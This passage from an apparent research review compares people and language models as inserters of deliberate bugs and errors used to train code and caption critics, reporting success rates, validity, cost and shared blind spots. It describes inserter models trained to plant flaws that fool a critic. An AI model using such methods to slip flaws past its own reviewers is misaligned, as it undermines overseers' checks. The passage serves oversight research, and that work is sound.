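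By the last round of the main comparison, the student solved 31.7% of SWE-bench Pro, up from 27.7%. The researchers' own version of Self-Play SWE-RL reached 29.1%, or 29.9% with a teacher's repairs added. A critic project could do the equivalent by keeping bugs that the critic misses but a second reviewer can find.

### Planting errors in critiques

Outside code, models can plant errors by altering text that people have already checked. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, trained experts wrote critiques of video captions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then altered each critique to make a point wrong, leave out a needed correction, or keep the complaint but remove the fix. For example, it changed "the man is wearing black, not white" to "the man is wearing blue, not white".

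The researchers wanted to see which kind of error did the most harm in training, so the errors did not have to fool anyone. A model trained on the intact critiques chose the better of two captions 89.8% of the time. This fell to 67.2% when the training critiques were missing fixes, 56.6% when they were missing corrections, and 47.1% when they contained wrong points, which is slightly worse than guessing.

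Controlled errors like these are useful for experiments because the researchers know what changed. But the method depended on experts who had identified what was wrong with each caption. When Gemini watched the videos and wrote the critiques itself, a model trained on those critiques scored only 62.0%.

### How models compare with people

None of these projects gave paid inserters and models the same task, so the comparison has to combine evidence from different kinds of work.

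**Realism.** Sonwane and colleagues compared bugs that a coding agent planted on purpose, bugs it introduced by accident while adding features, and bugs recreated by undoing changes that people had made to real software. The deliberate bugs were mostly of a few types, such as faulty record-keeping within the program or accidental changes to shared data. The accidental bugs had a mix of types much closer to that of real projects, according to a classification done with a language model's help. They looked less natural by size:

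| Source of bugs | Average files changed | Average length of the change, in tokens | Share that Claude Sonnet 4 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 1.2 | 394 | 70.8% |
| Undone human changes | 2.6 | 353 | 63.5% |
| Planted by an agent | 1.3 | 435 | 54.6% |
| Accidents by an agent | 4.2 | 4,376 | 41.4% |

The accidental changes were long partly because they included the whole new feature. The agent that planted bugs on purpose was instructed to do so but not trained for it, so this isn't a full test of McAleese and colleagues' proposal. It does show that the bugs a model plants on purpose are not necessarily typical of its natural errors. Liang and colleagues mention a possible remedy, Anchored Self-Play, which uses reference examples to keep generated bugs similar to real ones.

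**Validity.** At first, 21.5% of the alterations by Chen and colleagues' inserter passed the check, rising to 33.6% after two rounds. About 94% of the mutants that students wrote in Code Defenders changed the program's behaviour. These rates are weak evidence of whether models or students are better, because changing a program's behaviour is much easier than making another model fail every time. Whether validity is part of the reward matters more. When Chen and colleagues stopped penalising alterations that failed the check, only 12.1% passed.

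Both people and models tend to repeat the same kinds of bugs. OpenAI's contractors rarely planted some of the errors that ChatGPT makes, and Wei and colleagues' inserter kept making one-line changes until it had better instructions. A project can change a model's instructions for thousands of bugs at once, but a model's bad habits can also affect thousands of bugs.

A trained model can probably produce another bug for less than a contractor can, but many of its attempts fail. In Chen and colleagues' last round, 33.6% of alterations were valid and 30.3% of those fooled the original critic, so the inserter needed about ten attempts for each success. Training can also be expensive. Wei and colleagues used 512 high-end processors for a standard run, which trained the solver as well as the inserter. OpenAI has not published what its contractors' bugs cost, so nobody outside the company can calculate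 which method is cheaper.

### What people may still add

People can contribute knowledge of the field a program is used in. An accountant may know that a payroll program should stop deducting a certain tax once an employee's earnings reach a limit, and could plant a bug there that looks harmless to a programmer. But a project gets this benefit only if it hires such people.

People are also more useful when no test can settle whether an error is real. Chen and colleagues used problems with known answers, and the two repair projects used software tests. No such test exists for a summary that leaves out an important detail, or for advice that is sensible for most readers but wrong for the person who asked. Someone has to explain the error, and a model's explanation would need checking too.

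Finally, human inserters may not share the critic's blind spots. Chen and colleagues started their inserter and critic from the same model, and Wei and colleagues used one model in both roles. If that model mistakenly predicts that Python's `round(4.5)` returns 5 rather than 4, it will not plant a bug that relies on this behavior, and it will not flag one in someone else's code.

A different model could also supply some of this independence. In one of Liang and colleagues' experiments, the teacher solved slightly fewer SWE-bench Pro problems than the student (192 compared with 199 out of 731) but could repair some planted bugs that the student could not. After learning from those repairs, the student solved 208 of the 688 problems that all the models had completed, up from 195. The gain is small, but it suggests that a teacher can be useful without being stronger overall if its abilities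 differ from the student's.
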